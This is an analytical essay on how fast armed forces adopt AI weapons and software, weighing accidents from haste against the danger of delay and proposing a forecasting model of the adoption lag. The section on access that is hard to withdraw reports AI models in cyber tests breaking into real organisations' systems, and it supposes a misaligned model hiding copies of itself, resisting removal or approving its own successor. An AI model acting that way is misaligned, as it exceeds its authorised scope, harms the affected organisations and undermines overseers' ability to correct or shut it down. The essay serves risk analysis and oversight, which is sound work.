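A ruler who doubts the officers' loyalty could use AI to bypass them, watching the battlefield through drone cameras and sending orders directly to the weapons. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and obey a single person. Some rulers would find that very attractive, since machines could be built never to object to orders. John Culver recalls in the CSIS collection that senior Chinese commanders at first opposed using the army against the Tiananmen Square protesters in 1989.

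But the ruler would then have to trust the people who build, update and guard the AI. If one of them secretly controlled it, they could use a robot brigade to stage a coup, with no soldiers in it who could refuse to take part. A ruler who feared this might keep the best models at headquarters, away from field commanders. That would be a serious disadvantage in a war with heavy jamming, because drones that lose contact with headquarters can keep operating only if they can act on their own.

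AI that bypasses officers also needs honest information. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a system the Soviet Union created in the 1980s to estimate the risk of a surprise American attack. KGB agents fed it bogus reports because they had to file something to show they were doing their jobs. Advanced AI could catch many such lies by checking reports against satellite pictures, but it would be harder to detect whether a brigade's crews had really practised or only signed the forms.

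The adoption lag could vary widely between uses of AI. A ruler who feared a coup might adopt surveillance and headquarters software within months but take many years to give field units AI they could use independently. More secure rulers would have less reason to delay giving it to field units.

### The same drone in different armies

Democratic and authoritarian governments often buy the same model of drone from the same exporter. Researchers could choose one model and record when each buyer received it, when a unit first used it and when most of the intended units could use it well. Studying a single model would largely remove differences in design and manufacturing. They could then group the buyers by regime type, by Talmadge's signs of coup risk and by whether they were at war. If authoritarian buyers with little fear of coups were as fast as democracies and those that feared coups were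 slower, coup risk would matter more than regime type. If authoritarian buyers were faster even in peacetime, there would be much more support for Horowitz's worry.

If China's military requested a trial system, then ordered thousands of copies and used them regularly in exercises, that would be good evidence of adoption. This sequence may be getting harder to trace, because the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. Promotions are easier to follow. If Xi fills the empty posts with officers who did well in difficult exercises, and their brigades receive AI tools they can use without asking headquarters, the purge will probably have shortened China's lag.

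## Is a shorter lag safer or more dangerous?

An army that adopts AI faster than its rivals gains little if its new weapons fail, hit the wrong people or escape its control. But an army that waits too long may face an opponent whose weapons are decades ahead. A shorter lag makes falling behind less likely, but it can make these failures more likely, depending on how the army saved the time and what it is adopting.

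### Accidents after hurried fielding

The US Army's M-16 rifle shows how two things that work separately can fail together. The rifle had done well in early trials with one kind of gunpowder. In 1964 the Army switched to another, which made the rifle fire faster and left more residue inside it. The Army then sent large numbers to Vietnam without solving the resulting problems. Soldiers had too few cleaning kits and little instruction, partly because many people believed the rifle hardly needed cleaning. Some soldiers died beside rifles that had jammed in combat. A House subcommittee harshly criticised the Army in October 1967. The remedies included a chrome-plated chamber and enough cleaning kits, which the Army could have provided before sending the rifle to war.

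Operators may also not know a system's limits. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that attacks radars. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the Patriot crew had trained mainly on generic threats. The battery had also gone to war without its communications equipment, which had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poorer picture of friendly aircraft. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot crews ran the system largely automatically and had learned to trust its software.

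Haste explains only part of the Patriot losses, because the system had been in service for nearly twenty years. Crews evidently don't learn where a machine goes wrong just because it has been in service for a long time.

Incomplete testing can save effort at first but lead to a recall later, even if the equipment turns out to be sound. In January 2009, while fighting two wars, the US Army recalled more than 16,000 sets of body armour after the Pentagon's inspector general found fault with the testing of some of the plates. The Army insisted that the armour was safe and called the recall a precaution.

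AI adds to these risks because every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with a 1% chance of failing on the first day of a war. If the failures are independent, about ten drones will fail, and the army will hardly notice. But if the drones all run the same model, and there is a 1% chance that an enemy finds a trick that fools it, the army has a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 at once, which could lose it the war. The average loss is ten drones in both cases.

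Different systems can also interact badly. Kreps reports that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds to their AI tools, so if two allied teams had the same video, one could fire at once while the other waited for a person to check. Testing each country's system alone would not reveal this problem.

Armed forces may be slow to foresee such dangers. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes the US military's optimism about new technology partly to its "can-do" culture and partly to programme managers who exaggerate to win resources. A manager who promises that AI will make a long test unnecessary has the same incentive to exaggerate.

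### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US airstrike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts are higher.

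The best-supported cause is old data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval base, and The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because military systems didn't share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Sources who spoke to CNN put more blame on people, saying that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since they may concern different warnings.

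AI's role is less certain. According to EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said the Maven Smart System recommended the school as a target because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted the system's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by 23 October.

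Staff using the same records could have made this mistake without AI. But Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the military seems not to have used enough of the saved time to check the records. It also had fewer people to check them. A US official quoted in a WHYY broadcast said cuts had shrunk the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian casualties by 90%, and Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site. Maven was nine years old by then, so the case is better evidence of the danger of using a fast system with too few checks than of adopting one too soon.

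The speed also did not bring the victory some leaders expected from it. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the targeting systems largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

### Access that is hard to withdraw

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, poses a different danger from the accidents above, which involve equipment that failed or people who misused it. Armed forces would give such a model access to classified networks, war plans, hacking tools and perhaps weapons, which few other users could provide.

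That access would be hard to take back. Once a headquarters uses a model to plan supply convoys, it may reassign the staff who did that work, and after a year the remaining staff may have forgotten how. If someone then suspects the model, the commander must either keep it or plan badly in the middle of a war. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, even though Claude was not resisting removal. A misaligned model could make its removal harder by recommending against it or by hiding copies of itself.

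Recent incidents make this less hypothetical, though none involved a military deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, and a military that wanted a model for cyberattacks would probably do the same.

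Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Armed forces run exercises on networks that resemble their real ones, so a model could also mistake a real military network for a simulated one. Few militaries could search their records as thoroughly as Anthropic did.

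These models were trying to complete hacking tasks, which is different from trying to seize power. It is harder to judge how likely a model is to have dangerous goals that nobody has noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In its own *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it is very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If one did, the company thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

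METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, judged the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its reasoning is still worrying for armed forces, because the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and greater capability is the main reason to adopt them.

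Some people who build the models are more worried. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

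The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say what share of employees agree with them. But they know these models better than any defence ministry does. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models gives it little time to find problems that the developers are still arguing about. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it, so faster adoption may not lead to effective use any sooner.

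### Ninety years behind

Delay can also cause deaths. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery had failed to track the missile because of a software timing error that grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Engineers had already written a correction, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

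Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a much larger version of this danger in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. His argument depends on the relative lag, the adoption lag measured by how far technology advances while the military waits. If technology advances at a steady pace, then:

relative lag = lag in calendar years × how many times faster technology advances than before

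If AI made technology advance 30 times faster, a military with a three-year lag would field weapons 90 years out of date by the old pace of progress (Davidson rounds the figure to 100).

| Adoption lag | Old pace | 3 times faster | 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years behind | 30 years behind | 300 years behind |
| 3 years | 3 years behind | 9 years behind | 90 years behind |
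| 4 months | 4 months behind | 1 year behind | 10 years behind |

A military could therefore halve its lag and still fall further behind. One with a ten-year lag today would have to cut it to four months to be no further behind than it is now.

The US military spends about $1 trillion a year. Davidson suggests that with technology 30 to 100 years ahead, a company or a group inside the government might defeat it for a hundredth of that, or $10 billion. No legitimate organisation would try, because only the military may buy weapons and it buys them slowly, so a group that ignored the rules would face no competition.

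The 90-year figure holds only if the faster pace lasts for the whole three years. If technology sped up only a year ago, a military with a three-year lag would be 32 years behind, with two of those years from the old pace and 30 from the one year at the new pace. That would still be about as large as the gap Aschenbrenner credits with winning the 1991 Gulf War. But the coalition in that war had hundreds of thousands of troops and far more than a hundredth of Iraq's budget. The hundredfold saving, which Davidson doesn't derive, is the weakest number in the argument.

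Nobody has shown that technology in general is close to advancing 30 times faster, though there are early signs that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low in July, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Faster AI research would not by itself make rocket motors improve as fast.

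### Factories and secrets

Davidson's small group would avoid the committees, but it would still need a factory. It might be able to afford the weapons. The drones and counter-drone systems that Central Command received in 2026 cost about $31,000 each on average, so $10 billion would buy some 320,000 of them. But the group would also need motors, batteries and explosives, which the Pentagon itself often struggles to get. And it would need ways to launch its weapons. An American defence company told Steckler that the catapults for larger drones in Ukraine are scarce and break after about twenty launches.

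AI that was decades ahead might design weapons that avoided these problems, but the rogue group would still have to build and test them. Physical work slows invention as well as adoption, since new materials and engines need experiments. It is a little inconsistent to assume that this work keeps the military's lag at three years while weapons technology advances at 30 times the old pace. The argument is stronger if approvals and budgets take up most of the three years, because a rogue group could skip them.

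Physical weapons are also harder to keep secret. Suppliers would notice large orders, neighbours would hear test flights, and satellites could photograph a new plant. A government that found the plant early could send the police. So a private company would probably struggle to build an army in secret.

The danger is greater if the group is part of the government. It could use a classified budget, existing factories and official secrecy, and workers who saw something odd might assume it was authorised. Whether or not the group is in government, software would be easier to hide than physical weapons. A company could develop a cyber weapon on computers it already owns. Anthropic had trouble finding all four of its own incidents, which suggests that even a developer acting in good faith can miss what happens on its systems. Disabling a military's networks therefore looks like a more plausible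 way to overpower it than building a secret fleet.

The doubts about releasing models make this worse. If AI companies kept their best models for internal use, armed forces could not deploy them carelessly, but the companies would have tools that their governments lacked, which is also dangerous. The Pentagon's 30-day target would not help, because the 30 days start at public release.

### Comparing the remedies

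The most useful remedy is to keep the checks but make them faster, which can be safer than either slow checks or none. Suppose two soldiers die each month for lack of a new jammer, and a three-month test would cut the chance of a fault that kills 100 people from 10% to 2%. The test would save eight lives on average, and six soldiers would die during the wait, so it is worth doing. If five soldiers were dying each month, 15 would die during the wait, and a sensible commander would skip the test. If AI cut the test to one month with the same results, only five would die during the wait, and the commander should keep the test.

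Steckler similarly wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight instead of removing them. Central Command offers a partial example. It tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI that compared each target's label with recent satellite pictures might well have detected a playground at Minab. This use of AI is sensible, but there is no public evidence yet of how well it works.

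The same calculation makes a weaker case for fast adoption when the risk is loss of control. Operators can switch off a faulty jammer, but they might not be able to switch off a misaligned model in charge of important networks, and the harm could be far greater than 100 deaths. Months of testing could be justified even if they reduced the probability of such harm only slightly. Armed forces should therefore adopt a general model with broad access more slowly than a drone with a narrow model.

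Davidson's first remedy is to automate procurement, which he admits will seem odd to people whose instinct is to delay military AI. Automation would address the danger of delay most directly, but could increase the danger of haste. If one model wrote the requirements, judged the bids and assessed the tests, a single flaw in it could affect every weapon the military bought. A misaligned model could approve its own successor. Using a different supplier's model for each job would help, as would requiring a person to approve anything that gave an AI more access.

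Slower technical progress would reduce both dangers. If technology advanced three times faster than before instead of 30 times, a three-year lag would leave a military behind by nine years of progress at the old pace instead of 90, even without procurement reform. Testers would also have longer to study each model. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. But a country that slowed down alone could fall behind one that didn't, and an agreement to slow down together would need to be verified. Cotra warns that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, so inspectors would not yet know exactly what to check.

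Incident reporting is easier to set up and needs no treaty. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation include a record of the time, the model version and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can work out what happened. The records also have to reach people who can act on them. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab was a kind of incident report, and it failed because the people choosing targets never saw it. The initial report on the strike has also been held up, according to lawmakers, who said that an investigator submitted it in April and that Central Command had kept it since (Egypt Independent, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final public accounting more than 120 days after the strike.

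Companies have reasons for secrecy too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Armed forces could similarly share details of faults confidentially with every unit and supplier that uses the same model, and publish only the number and severity of the faults.

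### Testing both dangers

The Pentagon could test how hard it is to withdraw a model by ordering one command, without warning during an exercise, to stop using it within 48 hours. Observers would record which tasks failed, how long staff took to resume them by hand and whether any copy or password remained active. If the command recovered within two days, fast adoption would be less dangerous. If it still depended on the model after a month, the Pentagon should probably limit the model's access before adopting a more capable one.

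Governments could test Davidson's argument on a small scale. A team of engineers would get the best available AI, $10 million and a year to build something that could beat an ordinary company of soldiers in an exercise. A second team would try to detect the project from purchase records and satellite images. If the engineers won undetected, and did so again with better models against larger opponents, delay would look like the more urgent danger. If they spent the year waiting for parts, or the second team found them within weeks, governments would have more time.

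For every urgent request for ordinary weapons, armed forces could record estimates of how many casualties the equipment could have prevented while troops waited for it, and how many people its faults killed or injured after it arrived. Over several years, the totals would show which kinds of equipment the military should have fielded sooner and which it should have tested for longer.

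## How a forecast can make the lag depend on AI capability

Whether haste or delay is the greater danger depends partly on how long adoption will take once AI is much better than it is now. Past lags include years of drafting, redesign and analysis, which AI is likely to shorten. Adding the average past lag, say ten years, to the date when advanced AI arrives doesn't account for this. If AI arrived in 2030, the forecast date for armies using its weapons effectively would be 2040, whether AI did skilled work twice as fast as people or a thousand times as fast.

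A forecast can also make the opposite mistake and let the lag fall to zero, so that a weapon counts as adopted on the day AI can design it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that recent economic models of advanced AI often make a similar assumption, that automated work turns into economic value without friction.

Survey answers are a poor guide to the lag too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, discusses a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Some of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording rather than an expected lag, because the researchers' answers depended heavily on how the survey framed the question.

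A better forecast would make the lag a function of how much AI speeds up skilled work.

### A model with floors

The illustrative model below uses the 120-month programme again, but gives each stage a floor, the shortest time it can take no matter how capable the AI is. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Months now | Floor | Work AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and funding | 24 | 2 | 22 |
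| Design and software | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| Production set-up | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Testing | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Training and doctrine | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 33 | 87 |

The floors stand for things like officials making up their minds, workers installing machine tools, live trials in different seasons and crews practising together. If AI does the remaining work s times faster, the lag in months is:

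L(s) = 33 + 87/s

With no speed-up, s is 1 and the lag is 120 months. It falls to 62 months at s = 3 and about 42 at s = 10, and it never goes below 33. This is Amdahl's law expressed in months. The limit is lower than the 60 months in the earlier example because here AI can shorten part of every stage instead of only the first two.

Raising s from 1 to 3 shortens the lag by 58 months, which is most of the possible reduction. Raising it from 3 to 10 saves another 20 months, and even infinitely fast AI would save fewer than nine months more.

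Using one value of s for all the work hides differences in how much AI speeds up each kind of work. Suppose AI did the design work 20 times faster but everything else only twice as fast. The 87 months of work would then take about 28, equivalent to an overall s of about 3. A forecaster who based s on the most impressive demonstration of AI design would therefore predict much too short a lag.

AI will also improve while a programme is under way. Suppose s is 1 at the start and doubles every year. If the programme did all the work that AI can speed up first, it would finish after about 64 months. If it could start with the steps that AI can't shorten, it would finish after about 43 months, because better AI would be available when the rest of the work began. Real programmes are probably closer to the slower case, since a lot of design has to come before trials and training. A forecast therefore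 needs to project AI capability over the whole programme, not just at the start.

### When better AI adds work

Suppose the extra testing that more capable AI may need comes to four months for each doubling of s. The number of doublings is log₂(s), so the formula becomes:

L(s) = 33 + 87/s + 4 log₂(s)

As AI improves, faster work at first saves more time than the extra testing adds. The lag is shortest, at about 54 months, when the two effects balance at s = 87 × ln(2)/4, or about 15. Beyond that point, better AI makes the lag longer.

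The table compares this version with the basic one and with a wartime version.

| Speed-up s | Basic model | With growing testing burden | Wartime, no extra burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 months | 120 months | 83 months |
| 3 | 62 | 68 | 44 |
| 10 | 42 | 55 | 30 |
| 15 | 39 | 54 | 28 |
| 30 | 36 | 56 | 26 |
| 100 | 34 | 60 | 25 |

With the testing burden included, the lag hardly changes between s = 10 and s = 30. Progress in AI no longer shortens the lag in that range, which matters more than the exact turning point.

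The four months per doubling should apply only to the AI inside the weapon, while s depends on the AI that the engineers use. A missile with simple AI or none would therefore avoid most of the burden. If AI also became much better at finding faults, the burden might shrink instead of growing.

In wartime, officials can waive some work and lower some floors. The wartime column uses the earlier assumption that war cuts requirements and funding to two months and testing to five. If one of the two months and four of the five are floors, the floors add up to 24 months and the remaining work to 59, so the lag is 24 + 59/s. War saves 37 months without AI but only about 12 at s = 10, partly because AI would have sped up much of the waived work anyway. But in peacetime, no improvement in AI would save the nine months that war takes off the floors.

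### From a curve to a range of outcomes

A single curve would be too precise, because major programmes already take very different lengths of time. In Antón's data, the fastest reached initial capability 0.7 years after formal approval and the slowest took 21.2 years. The middle half took between 4.9 and 9.8 years.

A forecast should therefore give a probability for each possible lag, conditional on stated levels of AI capability and urgency. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing AI forecasts on conditional questions because officials can't tell from a probability alone how their choices would change the outcome.

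To produce a forecast, a forecaster would fix s and assume either war or peace. A computer would then draw each floor, each amount of work and the testing burden at random from plausible ranges, calculate the lag and repeat this thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the range that contains 80% of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is. Repeating this for other values of s shows how much the lag depends on capability. To forecast the lag in a particular year, the forecaster would weight the results by the probability of each value of s in that year.

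As a rough check, suppose the median lag at s = 10 is 55 months and the spread is proportionally the same as in Antón's data. Half of all programmes would then take between about 36 and 72 months. This range is wide even without any uncertainty about how good the AI is.

Software, cheap drones and major platforms need separate parameters. The ones in this table are also invented.

| | Floors | Work AI could speed up | Extra testing per doubling | Lag now | Lag at s = 3 | Lag at s = 10 |
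|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 months | 10 months | 0.5 months | 12 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| Cheap drones | 8 | 16 | 1 | 24 | 15 | 13 |
| Major platforms | 33 | 87 | 4 | 120 | 68 | 55 |

Civilian experience supports separating them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical AI that diagnoses as well as humans in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. The report adds that experts disagree about whether such gaps will narrow quickly or persist.

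A forecast should give its widest ranges to the floors. If the floors for a major platform could total 20 to 50 months, the lag at s = 10 would be 42 to 72 months, including the testing burden. Tripling s from 10 to 30 would change the lag by less than a month. Once AI is fairly capable, a forecaster would learn more from studying test ranges and factories than from a better estimate of s.

Delays also tend to occur together. A contractor that is short of engineers may be late with the design, the test aircraft and the training manuals. Postponed tests and production decisions, like those GAO found in 2026, can hold up later steps.

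Suppose the length of each of the five stages has a standard deviation of six months. If the stages vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 6 × √5, or about 13 months, because quick stages often offset slow ones. If every pair of stages has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 23 months. A simulation that drew correlated stages independently would therefore greatly underestimate the probability of very short and very long lags.

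### Measuring capability by work done

The model requires a value for s, which benchmark scores don't provide. Accuracy on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% by 2024, but nobody could calculate from those figures how much sooner a missile would reach its unit. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data.

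METR's time horizon is somewhat better. It is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that an AI can complete on its own with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But it doesn't measure how quickly the AI finishes, and a programme office couldn't accept safety analyses that were wrong half the time.

Timing AI on real programme work, such as updating a maintenance manual or explaining a failed flight test, would be more useful, provided the time includes everything needed before someone can use the result. Suppose a task takes a team 30 days. AI does it in one day, people need five days to check it, and one result in five is so poor that both steps have to be repeated. The task then takes 7.5 days on average, so s is 4, although the AI alone was 30 times faster than the team. Much of the future growth in s could come from quicker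 checking and fewer failures.

### What published models assume

Economists have long studied adoption lags, but few of their models connect the lag to AI capability. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn did the best-known work on how long countries take to adopt new technologies. They found an average of 47 years, with large differences between countries and between technologies (*Technology Diffusion Study by Diego A. Comin and Bart Hobijn*, 2008).

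*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, with a range from 117 years for mechanical spindles (1779) to two years for 4G mobile networks (2009). Lags were about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, or about two-thirds shorter over a century.

That trend relates the lag to a technology's date of invention, not its capability, so it is weak grounds for predicting a very short lag for military AI. It also has exceptions, such as solar power, which dates from 1954 but had an average lag of 56 years, compared with 39 years for cars, which date from 1885. The decline was much steeper for technologies invented after 1990, at 5.7% a year, but the only ones in that group were 2G, 3G and 4G. Each could build on the network before it, so their record is a better guide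 to the lag for software updates than for submarines. Fink and colleagues also found that differences between technologies explained about twice as much of the variation as differences between countries, which is another reason to give drones and warships separate parameters.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models AI capability and adoption separately. Capability grows exponentially, while adoption follows an S-shaped curve with its own speed, midpoint and ceiling. If capability grew twice as fast, the adoption curve would not change. This is a more sophisticated version of the mistake of assuming a fixed lag, but letting the speed of adoption depend on capability could correct it.

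The closest published model to L(s) is in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, 2019). The paper is about why productivity grew slowly after the 2008 financial crisis, not about AI. In its data on 26 production technologies, companies adopted them faster in booms than in recessions. In the model, skilled workers turn unused technologies into usable ones. The chance of success in each quarter rises with the amount of skilled labour raised to the power 0.925, and the average lag in quarters is one divided by that chance. Anzoategui and colleagues set the normal lag at five years.

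If AI supplied ten times as much skilled labour for adoption, the chance of success would rise 8.4-fold and the average lag would fall to about seven months. With a hundred times as much labour, the formula would give a chance above 100%. Anzoategui and colleagues never meant it for such large changes, and an ordinary recession can't show whether the lag has a minimum. But the model is good evidence that lags respond to effort, and it shows how quickly a lag can approach zero without a minimum.

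*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) comes closest to including floors, though it models research rather than adoption. In standard growth models, progress can be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make and test changes in sequence. His model therefore limits how much research can usefully happen at once, but better tools can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes in parallel.

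This suggests that the floors in L(s) shouldn't be permanent either. If better simulators and robots lowered all the floors by 10% with each doubling of s, the lag before any extra testing would be 32 months instead of 42 at s = 10, and 17 months instead of 34 at s = 100. But the tools have to be built first, and until then even a million copies of an AI wouldn't lower the floors.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply, so no task has an adoption lag and only the weak links hold growth back. If AI continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in this faster case, the floors for a weapon programme could remain in place for decades.

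Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. If automation spread that quickly in the military, the floors in L(s) would fall quickly as AI improved. But a model of economic growth can't show how quickly a test range or a crew's training would change.

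*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human checking as the final bottleneck. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that people had to oversee would limit how fast it got done, which resembles a floor on the lag. Assuming a growing testing burden is more pessimistic, because the amount of checking then rises as AI improves.

All these models leave out the possibility that an organisation might deliberately wait for better AI. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a small pilot, or wait. Deploying brings immediate benefits, but the installed system may capture only part of later progress. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying if:

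k × P > ρ × (k + d)

Here k is the firm's present skill with AI, d is the skill it would gain by deploying now, P is the chance that deploying later would be worthwhile, and ρ is the share of future progress that the installed system could capture. If k is 1, d is 0.2 and P is 80%, the condition holds whenever ρ is below two-thirds.

A navy might reason in the same way about fitting an AI planner to every ship. If each new model needed new computers and another round of integration, rapid progress would be a reason to try the planner on two ships and delay the rest. The lag would then depend on how fast AI was improving as well as how good it was. The navy would have less reason to wait if its hardware and software let it swap one model for another. But Tewari leaves out competition, and a navy that keeps waiting may have to fight before the better model arrives.

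### The data a forecaster would need

Almost none of the parameters in L(s) has a good military estimate. Armed forces could collect most of the data without new technology.

| To estimate | Useful data |
|---|---|
| Floors | Fastest times for each step, including in war and when money was plentiful |
| Work AI could speed up | Days of skilled work, waiting and physical activity in each step |
| Speed-up s | The same tasks repeated with each generation of AI, including checking and rework |
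| Testing burden | Testing time for successive AI models doing the same military job |
| Shared delays | Planned and actual dates for every step of the same programmes |
| Effect of war | Waivers granted, time saved and faults found afterwards |

The fastest time on record gives only an upper limit on a floor, because it may include work that AI could speed up. Among missile and munition programmes approved since 2010, the fastest in Antón's data reached initial capability in 2.3 years (about 28 months) without advanced AI. The invented floors for production, testing and training add up to 30 months, which looks slightly too high for missiles. However, Antón's figure covers only the time to the first units, while the model covers the time until use is widespread.

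Programmes that haven't finished should stay in the data. A programme approved in 2018 that still had no initial capability in 2026 would have a lag of at least eight years. Survival analysis, a standard set of statistical methods, uses such partial information and would avoid the bias in Antón's comparison of older and newer programmes.

Separating capability from urgency will be harder, since both have been rising in the United States. Data from several countries would help, especially if some got much better AI in peacetime while others went to war without it.

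Sarma and colleagues point out that few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their target dates, so nobody knows whose methods work. Forecasts of military adoption can be checked sooner because a programme has many short steps. Before each new generation of AI, forecasters could publish how long they expected the next test report, training course or software update to take. If s tripled on the timed tasks but the steps took as long as before, either the floors would be higher than the forecasters had assumed or the military wouldn't be using the AI where it would save time.
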